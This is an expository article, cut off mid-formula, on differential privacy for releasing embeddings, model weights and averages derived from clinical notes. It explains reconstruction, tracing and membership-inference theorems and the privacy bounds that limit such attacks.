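# Differential privacy, reconstruction attacks and the release of learned representations

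## What is released, what is attacked and what differential privacy promises

A randomised computation on personal data has differential privacy (DP) if changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by no more than a stated amount, so the output reveals little about what that record contained. Organisations usually achieve this by adding random noise to what they publish, which makes it less accurate. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, introduced the definition in 2006. It followed Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim's theorem that anyone who publishes enough reasonably accurate statistics about a dataset has in effect published most of the dataset.

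Suppose a hospital wants to let an outside research group use 10,000 clinical notes without sending the text. It runs each note through an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, and sends the lists. Each list, or vector, is the note's embedding. Notes about similar things get embeddings that lie close together, so the researchers can search the collection, group it by diagnosis or train a classifier on it without reading the notes.

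A row of 768 decimals looks anonymous, but it can reveal information about a patient. The encoder computed that row from one note, and a row that is useful for finding similar notes has to carry a fair amount of what the note is about. Experimenters have recovered text from unprotected embeddings. How much a recipient can learn depends on exactly what the hospital hands over and on what the recipient already knows.

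### Weights, vectors and averages

The phrase "learned representation" covers three quite different things that the hospital might release.

It could train the encoder on its own notes and publish the encoder's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. This would not release any note's vector, but the weights may retain information about the notes.

It could publish one vector per note, as in the example. Each row of that file depends on a single patient's note, and the encoder may well be a public one trained without any hospital records.

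Or it could publish an aggregate, such as the average of all 10,000 vectors. Each note then contributes one part in 10,000 to what the recipient sees.

*How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) lists the points at which an outsider might observe a machine learning system, from the raw data through the gradients and weights to the finished model's predictions. Its rule of thumb is that privacy is easier to achieve the further from the data the noise is added. Embeddings are hard to place on that list because they come out of a finished model, as predictions do, but each one represents a private record almost as directly as the raw data does.

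### What an attacker might want

A reconstruction attack tries to recover the content of a record from the release. When the release is an embedding, this is called embedding inversion. For example, given the embedding of a discharge summary, the attacker writes out the summary or something close to it. Membership inference is less ambitious and tries only to determine whether a particular patient's record is in the dataset. If the dataset comes from an HIV clinic, that alone can reveal a diagnosis. In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a record and wants the rest. An employer who has an employee's age, postcode and admission date, for example, might try to infer whether the admission was for alcohol. One correct guess proves little, because the employer's success rate has to be higher than the baseline, which is the rate at which the same employer would have guessed right without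 seeing the release.

Auxiliary information is everything the attacker knows from elsewhere. A newspaper report of a road accident is auxiliary information about a note from the emergency room that night. The encoder is too, if the recipient can run it, because the recipient can then write candidate notes, embed them and see which one matches the hospital's vector. Vadhan (2017) explains in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* that removing names, addresses and birth dates from a dataset does not work because the remaining data, combined with auxiliary information, is often enough to identify people.

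Releasing an exact average can also expose a patient's data. An attacker who knows 9,999 of the 10,000 notes can multiply the average by 10,000, subtract the 9,999 known vectors, and recover the last patient's vector. Researchers call an attacker who knows every record except the target's an informed adversary. Few real attackers know that much, but a guarantee that holds against this one doesn't need to be revised whenever someone thinks of a better-informed attacker.

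### The definition

Write M for the randomised computation, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The same holds with D and D′ swapped, so the two probabilities are always within a factor e^ε of each other. ε is called the privacy budget. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5. At ε = 0, neighbouring datasets must give identical output distributions. Any dataset can be turned into any other by changing one record at a time, so all datasets must then give the same distribution. The release is then perfectly private but contains no information about the data.

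Authors disagree about what "differ in one record" means. Some mean that a record is added or removed, others that it is replaced with a different one. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the replacement version is roughly twice as strong at the same ε, so budgets from two papers may not be comparable.

The PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* stresses that the definition applies to the process, not to its output. Nobody can establish that a file of embeddings is differentially private without knowing how the hospital made it.

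The oldest example, a survey method called randomised response, predates the definition by four decades. Warner proposed it in the 1960s for subjects people lie about. Suppose a health service asks its nurses whether they have ever falsified a chart. Each nurse flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the nurse flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. A nurse who has falsified a chart says yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and one who has not says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so the procedure is ε-differentially private with ε = ln 3, about 1.1. The health service can still estimate how many nurses have falsified a chart. If 400 of 1,000 nurses say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second coin. That leaves about 150 yeses among about 500 truthful answers, or 30%.

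Now take a manager who thinks it an even chance that one particular nurse did it, and who hears that nurse say yes. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3, from 1:1 to 3:1, and the manager's belief goes from 50% to 75%. A no would take it down to 25%. Nothing in the argument depends on coins. For any ε-differentially private release, an informed adversary who starts with belief p ends with at most

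e^ε·p / (1 + (e^ε − 1)·p),

whatever the output and however clever the analysis.

This bound loosens quickly as ε grows. It allows a 10% suspicion to rise to 94% at ε = 5 and to more than 99.9% at ε = 10. Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 a strong guarantee for a machine learning model and ε ≤ 10 a reasonable one, though they describe the latter as a widely used but undocumented goal. Budgets near 10 therefore have to be justified by something other than this bound, such as experiments or theorems about attacks that are harder than telling two datasets apart.

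For neural networks, engineers rarely use the pure definition. They use (ε, δ)-DP, which has a small extra allowance:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Vadhan interprets δ as an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure. For example, a program that publishes each note in full with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the inequality even at ε = 0. With 10,000 notes and δ = 1/10,000, it exposes one patient on average, which is why the usual advice is to keep δ far below one over the number of records. When the mechanisms people actually use fail, the privacy loss somewhat exceeds ε, but no note is published in full.

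### Sensitivity and Gaussian noise

The amount of noise a release needs depends on its sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one record can change the quantity before noise is added. A count of diabetic patients has sensitivity 1. A sum of hospital bills has no finite sensitivity, because one bill could be arbitrarily large, so the publisher has to cap the bills and accept the resulting distortion. For vectors, Δ is the greatest distance that one record can move the result, and the publisher caps the length of each record's vector.

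The Gaussian mechanism adds to each coordinate an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It cannot satisfy pure ε-DP. Put two bell curves side by side, one for D and one for D′, and far out in the tails the ratio between them grows without limit. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, supplied a definition that fits this noise better. It works with the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the observed output under D and its probability under D′. Pure DP caps the loss at ε. Under Gaussian noise the loss itself follows a bell curve, with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, where

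ρ = Δ² / 2σ².

Zero-concentrated differential privacy with budget ρ, or ρ-zCDP, requires the loss of any mechanism to be at least as well behaved as that. Formally, D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρα for every α > 1. Here D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D_α(P ‖ Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln ∫ (dP/dQ)^α dQ.

A privacy budget under one definition implies a budget under another. A release with ε-DP also has (ε²/2)-zCDP, and a release with ρ-zCDP also has (ε, δ)-DP with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), for any δ above zero. For example, ρ of about 1.05 implies ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026, *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*).

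The hospital caps every embedding at length 1, so replacing a note moves that note's vector by at most 2 and the average of 10,000 vectors by at most 0.0002. With a budget of ρ = 0.5, releasing the average requires noise with σ = 0.0002. Over 768 coordinates, that noise forms a vector of length about 0.006, which is negligible for most purposes. If the hospital instead publishes the individual vectors under the same budget, the sensitivity is 2 and so is σ. Each vector, whose own length is at most 1, then receives noise of length about 55. The average needs far less noise because averaging divides each note's contribution by 10,000 before the noise is added.

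### Post-processing and composition

By the post-processing property, nothing computed from a differentially private output can weaken the guarantee, provided the computation does not go back to the data. The guarantee still holds if the recipient plots the noisy average, trains on it, or attacks it with methods not yet invented.

Each further release from the same data uses more of the privacy budget. If two releases draw their noise independently, the probability of seeing both outputs is the product of the separate probabilities, so the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply and the budgets add. This property is called composition, and it holds for ρ as well. Adding the ε values gives a safe but pessimistic bound, because some outputs favour D and others favour D′, and these partly cancel. A hundred releases at ε = 0.14 each add up to ε = 14. Converting each to zCDP gives a total of ρ = 0.98,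 which translates back to ε of about 8.3 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

### What counts as one record

The hospital must also decide what counts as a "record". This choice, called the unit of privacy, matters as much as the budget. If each note is a record, a patient with many notes gets much less than the stated protection. Under zCDP the budget for a group of k records is k²ρ, so ρ = 0.5 per note becomes ρ = 200 for a patient with 20 notes. The hospital can cap the number of notes per patient, or treat all of a patient's notes as a single record and add more noise.

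The unit of protection is harder to define for text, which has no natural rows. Google's VaultGemma is a language model with one billion parameters, downloadable weights and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) defines the unit as a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). A long document spreads over several sequences. The sampling could also draw one document up to seven times, though the figure was below three for most sources, and repeated sequences count as separate units. Under Vadhan's general rule for groups of records, a short document that appeared in seven sequences is guaranteed only ε = 14, with δ around 0.0009. That rule covers the worst case, and a sharper analysis of the training run might give better figures. Still, the guarantee of ε ≤ 2 applies to a single sequence, not to a whole document or to all the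 documents one person wrote.

### Who adds the noise

In the central model, a curator holds everyone's data, computes the result and adds noise once. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that this allows the least noise for a given privacy budget. However, people have to trust the curator. In the local model, each person adds noise to their data before sharing it, so they don't have to trust anyone. The inequality must then hold for any two values that a single record could take.

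Randomised response, a local method, is much less accurate than having a trusted curator add noise to the true count. With 10,000 respondents and ε = ln 3 in both cases, the estimated number of guilty nurses is typically off by about 87 under randomised response and by a little over 1 with a curator. Vadhan shows that, in general, the error in an estimated proportion shrinks like 1/(ε√n) for randomised response and like 1/(εn) for a curator, so the gap widens as the survey grows. If participants can run a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of their contributions, each needs to add only about 1/√n of the noise that the local model would require, which recovers much of the lost accuracy.

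A hospital that adds noise to each embedding separately faces the same problem as in the local model, even though it is a trusted curator. The recipient sees every noisy vector, without any averaging beforehand to reduce the noise.

### Training an encoder with differential privacy

For weights, the standard method is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one (the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the error on that example), averages the gradients and takes a small step. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, made two changes. Before averaging, they shorten every gradient longer than a threshold C to length C, so that no example can add more than C to the sum. Then they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum. This is the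 Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C, repeated at every step. They add noise during training rather than once to the finished weights because there is in general no useful bound on how far one example can move the final weights of a deep network, and noise sized for the worst case would make the model useless.

A training run takes thousands of steps, and under composition each step adds to the bound on total privacy loss. Random sampling lowers this bound because any given example is absent from most batches. Abadi and colleagues lowered it further by tracking the distribution of the privacy loss over the whole run. With batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, they obtained ε = 1.26, where the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. The guarantee holds against an attacker who has the full weights and may even control the rest of the training data. Private training can greatly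 reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, Ponomareva and colleagues reported in 2023 that the best private model trained without extra data reached 32.4% at ε = 8, against 76.8% for the same model without privacy.

The guarantee covers only the records that went through DP-SGD. A hospital would probably start from an existing encoder and fine-tune it on its notes. Using DP-SGD during fine-tuning protects those notes but not the text used to pretrain the encoder. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

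The guarantee also does not cover the notes that the finished encoder later turns into embeddings. Post-processing extends the weights' differential privacy only to what is computed from the weights alone. An embedding also depends on a note, which enters the encoder without any noise, so differentially private weights do not make the embeddings safe to share. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a model that changes an image's style but not its content. However privately the model was trained, a private photograph put through it still shows the same scene. The same problem affects the hospital's encoder with every new admission. It affects even the notes used in training, because embedding them is a new use of the data that the training privacy budget does not cover.

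## Theorems showing that accurate answers let an attacker rebuild a dataset

Noise makes a release less useful, so the hospital has a reason to add less of it than differential privacy requires. In *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved that if a publisher answers enough questions about a dataset accurately enough, an attacker can work out nearly all of the data from the answers, however the publisher produced the errors in them.

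Suppose a hospital has n patients, and each has one secret bit, which is 1 if the patient has HIV and 0 otherwise. The attacker already knows everything else about them, such as age, postcode and admission date. The hospital answers counting queries, such as how many patients over 40 from a certain postcode have HIV, but nobody can ask about a patient by name. Each query uses the known details to select a subset of the patients, and the true answer is the number of ones in that subset.

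Exact answers are easy to exploit. In an example from *Reconstruction Attacks* (Wu, 2021), an employer asks how many staff who joined before a certain date have some medical condition, then moves the date by one day and asks again. If the answers are 417 and 418, and only one person joined that day, the employer learns that this person has the condition. Suppressing small counts doesn't help, because both counts are large. Adding a little noise to each answer would prevent this attack, but Dinur and Nissim's attacks combine many answers and still work with much more noise.

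### Every subset count

In the first attack, the attacker gets a count for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, each within E of the true count. The attacker then searches all 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits for one whose own subset counts are all within E of the published ones. Such a string always exists, because the true data meets this condition.

Any consistent candidate is wrong about at most 4E patients. Suppose one were wrong about more. Each mistake turns a true 1 into a 0 or a true 0 into a 1, so one of these kinds affects more than 2E patients. Call those patients W. The queries cover every subset, so one of them counts the 1s in W, and the attacker doesn't need to know which. Everyone in W has the same true bit and the opposite candidate bit, so the true count and the candidate's count differ by the size of W, which is more than 2E. But the published answer is within E of both counts, so they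 can differ by at most 2E, a contradiction.

With 10,000 patients, an error of up to 100 in every count leaves at most 400 bits wrong, so the attacker gets at least 96% right. With an error of up to 500, the attacker still gets at least 80% right, compared with 50% for random guessing. The proof makes no assumption about the bits, so it holds even if HIV status is unrelated to anything else in the records. The attacker is therefore learning about these particular patients and not about a pattern in the population.

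The theorem matters for anyone who publishes a table, even though nobody can ask 2^10,000 questions, because the recipient can compute as many answers from the table as they like. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar report in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (2007) that research statisticians often plead for a "noisy table" that would give accurate answers to questions they haven't thought of yet. No such table can be accurate for every subset and also protect the people in it. A file of noisy embeddings also fails to protect them if recipients can use it to estimate accurately how many patients in any subgroup have a given diagnosis.

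### About n random subsets

The second attack needs only on the order of n queries, but the answers have to be more accurate. The attacker chooses each subset at random, flipping a coin to decide whether to include each patient.

If a candidate is wrong about m patients, each of those patients included in a random subset shifts the difference between the candidate's count and the true count up or down by 1. Some of the shifts cancel, but the difference still has a standard deviation of √m/2 across subsets. An answer with error at most E rules the candidate out whenever the difference exceeds 2E. Each query therefore has a fair chance of eliminating any candidate for which √m is several times E.

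Wu shows that a candidate wrong in at least 256E² places survives any one random query with probability at most 9/10, and 20n independent queries with probability at most (9/10)^(20n), which is less than 2^(−2n). There are only 2ⁿ candidates, so the chance that any such candidate survives is below 2^(−n). If E is far below √n, then 256E² is far below n, and any consistent candidate the attacker finds will be almost entirely correct.

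Searching 2ⁿ candidates would still take too long, so the attacker uses linear programming, a fast, standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The attacker lets each unknown bit be any number between 0 and 1, finds values whose subset sums match all the answers to within E, and rounds each value to 0 or 1. The analysis is harder, but the number of wrong bits is still at most a constant times E².

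The constant 256 is loose. For 10,000 patients it promises nothing once E passes 6. Cynthia Dwork and Sergey Yekhanin did better in 2008 by designing the queries, and Ullman (2017), in *Reconstruction Attacks*, gives a proof of their result that takes a few lines. Each query adds up the bits of some patients and subtracts the bits of the others, following one row of a Hadamard matrix H. This is a square array of +1s and −1s for which H·H is n times the identity matrix. If s is the vector of secret bits and e the vector of errors, the hospital's answers are a = Hs + e. The attacker multiplies them by H/n:

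Ha/n = s + He/n.

The squared length of the last term is at most E². The attacker rounds each entry and gets a bit wrong only if the error in that entry is at least 1/2, which adds at least 1/4 to the squared length. At most 4E² bits can therefore be wrong. With 10,000 patients and E = 10, that is at most 400 bits. If the attacker uses 2n ordinary counts instead of sums and differences, the bound is 16E².

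The best-known summary of these results is the "fundamental law of information recovery", which states that a publisher who answers too many questions too accurately cannot protect the privacy of the people in the data. In *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) trace this summary to a textbook by Dwork and Aaron Roth.

### Why the threshold is √n

All these bounds become useless once E² is close to n, and better proofs would improve them only slightly. Suppose the hospital picks a random fifth of its patients, computes every count on that fifth and multiplies by 5. Wu shows that the errors over 20n queries are then around √(n log n), only a little above √n. But the answers contain no information about the other four fifths, so the attacker has to guess those bits and will get about half of them wrong. No attack with that many queries can therefore succeed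 in general against errors much larger than √n.

Cohen and colleagues write that "preventing reconstruction attacks does not mean preserving privacy." Sampling, for example, defeats reconstruction but protects patients very poorly, since the 2,000 patients in the sample may lose all their privacy.

An attacker who makes more queries can tolerate more noise. With k random queries, the tolerable error is roughly √(n log(k/n)). When k reaches 2ⁿ, this is a fixed fraction of n, as in the exhaustive attack.

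People using the data can often accept errors of size √n. If the 10,000 patients are a random sample and the researchers want to learn about the wider population, a count near 5,000 already has a sampling error of about 50. Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2017) argue in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* that added noise of the same order is therefore tolerable.

Dwork, McSherry and Talwar showed that an attacker can recover nearly everything even if the publisher makes some answers arbitrarily wrong, as long as these are fewer than about 23.9% of the answers and the rest are accurate to well within √n. Their queries weight each patient by a random draw from a bell curve. They changed the linear program to minimise the total absolute difference between the published answers and the candidate's answers, which makes it insensitive to a few extreme values, as a median is.

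The 23.9% threshold arises because the differences between a wrong candidate's answers and the true ones follow a bell curve, and the largest 23.9% of those differences make up half of their total size. If a curator corrupts a smaller share of the answers, no wrong candidate can fit better than the truth. A curator who corrupts a larger share, and knows the queries when choosing the errors, can make the program output any dataset they choose. An attacker with unlimited computing time needs only slightly more than half of the answers to be accurate.

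Curators rarely choose errors that cleverly. A curator who adds independent noise, symmetric around zero, needs noise of order √n on almost every answer to prevent reconstruction.

### What differential privacy costs by comparison

Take 10,000 patients and 10,000 counting queries. Changing one patient's bit moves each count by at most 1, so it moves the whole list of answers by at most √10,000 = 100. That is the sensitivity, and at a budget of ρ = 1 the Gaussian mechanism needs noise with standard deviation

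σ = √(k/2ρ) = √(10,000/2) ≈ 71.

For n = 10,000, the reconstruction threshold √n is 100. DP adds roughly as much error as the theorem shows any method needs to prevent reconstruction, including methods that don't aim to satisfy DP.

Suppose the hospital thinks σ = 71 is excessive and uses σ = 10, which gives a budget of ρ = 50. If the attacker chose the queries from a Hadamard matrix, the error in each recovered bit has standard deviation 10/√n = 0.1. Rounding gives the wrong bit only when the error passes 0.5, or five standard deviations, so the attacker will almost certainly recover all 10,000 bits. At σ = 71, the error per bit has standard deviation 0.71, and rounding gets about 76% of the bits right. This no longer reconstructs the dataset, but it is well above the 50% baseline. To reduce the attacker's accuracy to 59%, the hospital needs ρ = 0.1, which means σ = 224, and that noise is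 about 2% of the number of patients.

The *Exposed!* survey describes DP as "free at the limit" because a publisher who wants to block reconstruction and membership inference has to add about this much noise anyway, at least when the queries are as varied as these.

### Tracing people from averages

Errors above √n rule out reconstruction from n queries, but they do not stop an attacker from finding out who is in the dataset. A tracing attack infers membership from published averages, and geneticists first encountered it in 2008 with statistics from genome studies. The attacker knows the target's d attributes, each coded as +1 or −1, and the published average of each attribute over n people.

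The attack in the *Exposed!* survey also needs the record of a random stranger from the same population. The attacker multiplies each of the target's attributes by the corresponding published average and adds up the products, then does the same for the stranger and subtracts the stranger's total from the target's. If the target isn't in the dataset, the target and the stranger are interchangeable, so the difference scatters around zero with a spread of at most about √d. If the target is in the dataset, their record has shifted each average towards its own value by about 1/n, which adds about d/n to the difference over d attributes. This shift is larger than the scatter when d/n exceeds √d, that is, when d exceeds n².

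Noise does not remove each person's influence of about 1/n on a published average, as long as the average stays roughly accurate. Suppose everyone in a dataset of n people has the value +1 for some attribute. Even a very rough published average must then be well above zero. If people are changed to −1 one at a time until everyone has −1, the published average must end well below zero. The total change is more than 1 over n steps, so each person moves the answer by more than 1/n on average. *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory* (2026) gives a quantitative version, known as the fingerprinting lemma. It assumes that the attribute is coded 0 or 1, that its frequency p in the population is uniformly random, and that the published value is always within 2/5 of the true average. The expected product of the published value and the sum of everyone's deviations from p is then at least 1/10, whatever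 the size of the dataset. It would be zero if the published value ignored the data.

More accurate averages make tracing possible with fewer attributes. If α is the average error on the scale from −1 to 1, the attacker needs about α²n² attributes, down to a minimum of about n when the averages are exact. The more accurate cases also require more reference records from the population. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of attributes needed is:

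| People in the dataset | Exact averages | Error of 0.1 | Error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 25,000,000 |

The theorem for noisy averages guarantees that the attacker can trace somebody, though not any particular person. The guarantee can hardly be stronger, because a publisher can compute the averages from a random sample without using anyone else's data. Averages with error α let the attacker trace about 1/α² people. At α = 0.1 that is about 100 people, roughly the number the publisher would have to sample for the same accuracy. If the publisher instead treats everyone alike by adding noise to the averages over the whole dataset, the attacker can trace every member once d reaches about n².

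Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, used the same idea to prove a lower bound on the number of people a private release needs. Their proof uses fingerprinting codes, a tool against film piracy that hides a different string of bits in each customer's copy. If several customers combine their copies, the studio can identify at least one of them, provided that the pirated copy matches their strings wherever those strings all agree. If the strings are instead the records in a database, and the average of each bit is published to within 1/3, then the published average is at least 2/3 wherever all the records have a 1 and at most 1/3 wherever they all have a 0. Rounding the averages therefore produces a valid pirated copy, and the studio's method can use it to identify someone in the database, which a differentially private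 release cannot allow.

The shortest such codes for n people have about n² bits, so any (ε, δ)-DP release of d averages with this very modest accuracy needs data from about √d people. Without privacy, data from about log d people is enough to estimate the population's averages.

### What this means for averaged vectors

Releasing the average of n embeddings with d coordinates each answers d questions, one per coordinate. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, analyse the tracing attack for vectors whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The attacker knows the population mean and scores the target by how closely the target's deviation from that mean lines up with the release's. Members score d/n on average, while non-members' scores are centred on zero with a spread of at most α√d,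 where α is the typical error per coordinate. The attack works when d is larger than n and α is well below √d/n. A DP algorithm with ε = 1/10 achieves an error of about √d/n, so there is almost no gap between the errors at which the attack works and those at which DP is possible.

For embeddings with 768 coordinates and a group of 100 notes, the threshold √d/n is about 0.28. The exact average of 100 notes typically differs from the population mean by 0.1 in each coordinate, which is small enough to allow tracing. For a ward with 20 notes the threshold is 1.4, so even an error as large as the natural variation between notes might not prevent tracing. For all 10,000 notes the threshold is 0.003 and sampling error alone is 0.01, so the theorem does not apply. The informed adversary from the previous section, who knows the other 9,999 notes, can still extract the last one from an exact average.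 These thresholds leave out constants, so they only indicate the scale.

Lower bounds with explicit constants can be weak at this size. *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles* (2025) proves that a DP average of vectors of length at most 1 has an expected error of at least 1/6 in the worst case, unless the algorithm reads at least √d/(18√log(1/δ)) records. For 768 coordinates that is less than one record, so the bound is trivial. For a gradient with a billion coordinates and δ = 10⁻¹⁵, the bound is about 300 records.

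Real embeddings also have correlated coordinates, so 768 of them may amount to far fewer separate questions. A hospital that knew the directions in which its vectors vary could therefore add less noise. In *Dimension-Free Private Mean Estimation is Impossible Without the Covariance*, Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) show that the hospital may lose this advantage if it has to learn those directions from the private data. When the vectors vary in only k of the d directions and there are well under k records, not knowing the directions can multiply the error by about √(d/k). With somewhat more than k records, a private algorithm can learn the directions and avoid this penalty.

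Published model weights can also reveal answers to queries. Suppose the hospital trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per coordinate, to predict HIV status from embeddings that the attacker already has. Training stops where the gradient is zero. At that point, for each of the 768 coordinates, a weighted sum of the secret bits equals a number the attacker can compute from the published weights. The *Exposed!* survey therefore treats published regression coefficients as answers to linear queries.

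### Few queries and structured queries

None of this shows that a particular release can be broken. The reconstruction theorems need about as many queries as there are people, and Dwork and Nissim point out in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that when a database is large, it is realistic to allow far fewer. If the hospital publishes only 100 counts about its 10,000 patients, ρ = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 7, which hardly anyone would notice.

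The queries also have to be varied enough to rule out every badly wrong candidate, which random subset queries do but a histogram doesn't. If the hospital counts its patients by age band, replacing one patient changes at most two of the counts by 1 each, so the sensitivity is √2 however many bands there are. At ρ = 1 the noise has standard deviation 1. Cohen and colleagues list histograms and threshold queries, such as the number of patients under each age, among the families that DP can answer with error far below √n.

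The *Exposed!* survey reports that tables crossing the secret bit with small combinations of ordinary attributes generally permit reconstruction once the number of published entries exceeds the number of people by a constant factor. These tables look much more like a histogram than like random subsets, so it is hard to tell by eye whether a release permits reconstruction.

The tracing theorems assume that the attributes are independent and that the publisher is unsure of the population's averages. A hospital that already knew those averages from another source could publish them without using its patients' data, and nobody could trace anyone. The convincing way to test whether a given release meets such assumptions is to attack it, as researchers did with the query system Diffix and the US Census Bureau did with its own tables.

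## Theorems limiting what an attacker can recover at a given privacy budget

The reconstruction and tracing theorems identify releases that are too accurate to be private. They don't help the hospital judge a differentially private release with a large budget, such as ε = 8. At that budget, the general bound on an informed adversary's belief allows a mild suspicion to become near certainty. But reconstructing a clinical note from scratch is much harder than confirming a suspicion, so a budget too large to prevent confirmation may still prevent reconstruction.

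### Reconstruction robustness

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, made this idea precise. Their attacker is the informed adversary, whose beliefs about the target before the release form a probability distribution π over possible records, known as the prior. The publisher picks a measure of error ℓ and a threshold η, and a guess within η of the truth counts as a successful reconstruction. A randomised computation M is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every set D₋ of other records and every attack R,

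Pr[ℓ(Z, R(M(D₋ ∪ {Z}))) ≤ η] ≤ γ.

No attacker comes within η of the target Z with probability above γ, where the probability is taken over both the noise in M and the draw of Z from π.

The right ℓ and η depend on what would harm the person. If the records are photographs of cars, a guess with the right number plate should count as a success even if the background is wrong. For clinical notes, the hospital might count any guess that contains the right diagnosis.

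The baseline κ is the success rate of the best fixed guess, made without seeing the release:

κ = max over z₀ of Pr[ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η].

For any ε-differentially private release, the attacker's success rate is at most e^ε·κ. Suppose the hospital swaps the target's record for a fixed dummy. The output then contains no information about the target, so every attack succeeds with probability at most κ. Putting the real record back changes one record, which multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε, including the set on which the attack succeeds. Averaging over the possible targets gives the bound.

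Gaussian noise does not satisfy pure DP, so Balle and colleagues proved a version that uses the Rényi divergence. If the divergence of order α between the outputs on neighbouring datasets is at most ε_α, then

success ≤ (κ·e^(ε_α))^((α−1)/α).

The exponent is below 1, which loosens the bound a little, and it approaches 1 as α grows, which gives back the bound for pure DP. A release with ρ-zCDP has ε_α = ρα for every α. Choosing the best α gives

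success ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²), provided ρ < ln(1/κ).

The bound therefore depends on how ρ compares with ln(1/κ), which can be very large for high-dimensional records. Suppose the attacker knows only that the target is a vector of length at most 1 in d dimensions and considers all such vectors equally likely. A fixed guess lands within η of the target with probability η^d, so ln(1/κ) is 532 when d = 768 and η = 1/2. A budget of ρ = 100 then limits the attacker's probability of success to e^(−171), even though this budget corresponds to ε of about 168 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and would normally count as no privacy at all. Balle and colleagues prove in general that for uniform and sufficiently spread-out Gaussian priors, any budget that grows more slowly than d makes reconstruction exponentially unlikely.

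### Rich secrets and simple attributes

At ε = 8 the factor e^ε is about 2,981. If the target's secret is one of a million equally likely values, an attacker recovers it with probability at most about 0.3%. If it is a yes/no attribute with even odds, the same formula gives a "probability" of 1,490, which is no limit at all. For N equally likely values, Balle and colleagues quote a sharper bound from earlier work on information leakage:

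success ≤ e^ε / (N + e^ε − 1).

For N = 2 this limit is e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 99.97% at ε = 8. No lower limit holds for pure DP in general, because randomised response attains this one. A nurse who tells the truth with probability 99.97% and lies otherwise satisfies ε = 8. For a four-digit PIN the limit at the same ε is 23%.

A large privacy budget can prevent an attacker from reconstructing detailed content while still exposing simple facts in the same record. Consider twenty independent yes/no attributes of one patient, each equally likely to be yes or no. There are about a million possible combinations, so at ε = 8 the chance of recovering all twenty attributes is below 0.3%. Any single attribute may still be almost completely exposed, and ε does not indicate which one. For example, an attacker may learn that a discharge summary mentions HIV without being able to reconstruct its text.

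A hospital that wants to protect every simple fact needs a differentially private release. Balle and colleagues consider an attacker who has narrowed the target to two records and thinks one is e^ε times as likely as the other. If, for every such pair, an attacker who sees the release can do no better than always name the likelier record, then the release must be ε-differentially private.

Rich content also loses its protection when it is predictable. The baseline κ is set by the most likely record, even if the attacker recovers a different one. If 2% of the hospital's notes consist of the same sentence saying that the patient did not attend, then κ for exact recovery is at least 2%, and the bound at ε = 8 places no limit on the attacker's success. An attacker could then recover a long and unusual note word for word without contradicting the theorem. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware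 Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) avoids this by computing the baseline for the particular guess an attacker makes. It also covers attackers who know less about the dataset.

### Tighter bounds from hypothesis testing

An attacker who can reconstruct records can also test whether a candidate record was in the data, by running the reconstruction and answering yes if the result lands within η of the candidate. If the candidate was not in the data, the output is unrelated to it, so the attacker wrongly answers yes with probability at most κ. If the candidate was in the data, the attacker answers yes whenever the reconstruction succeeds. A reconstruction attack with a 30% success rate therefore gives a membership test that detects 30% of members with a false-alarm rate of at most κ.

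Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*, used this connection to tighten the bounds. Let f(a) be the smallest share of members that any test can miss if its false-alarm rate is at most a. Then

success ≤ 1 − f(κ).

For a release with (ε, δ)-DP, this gives e^ε·κ + δ. For Gaussian noise the whole curve f is known, and the bound becomes

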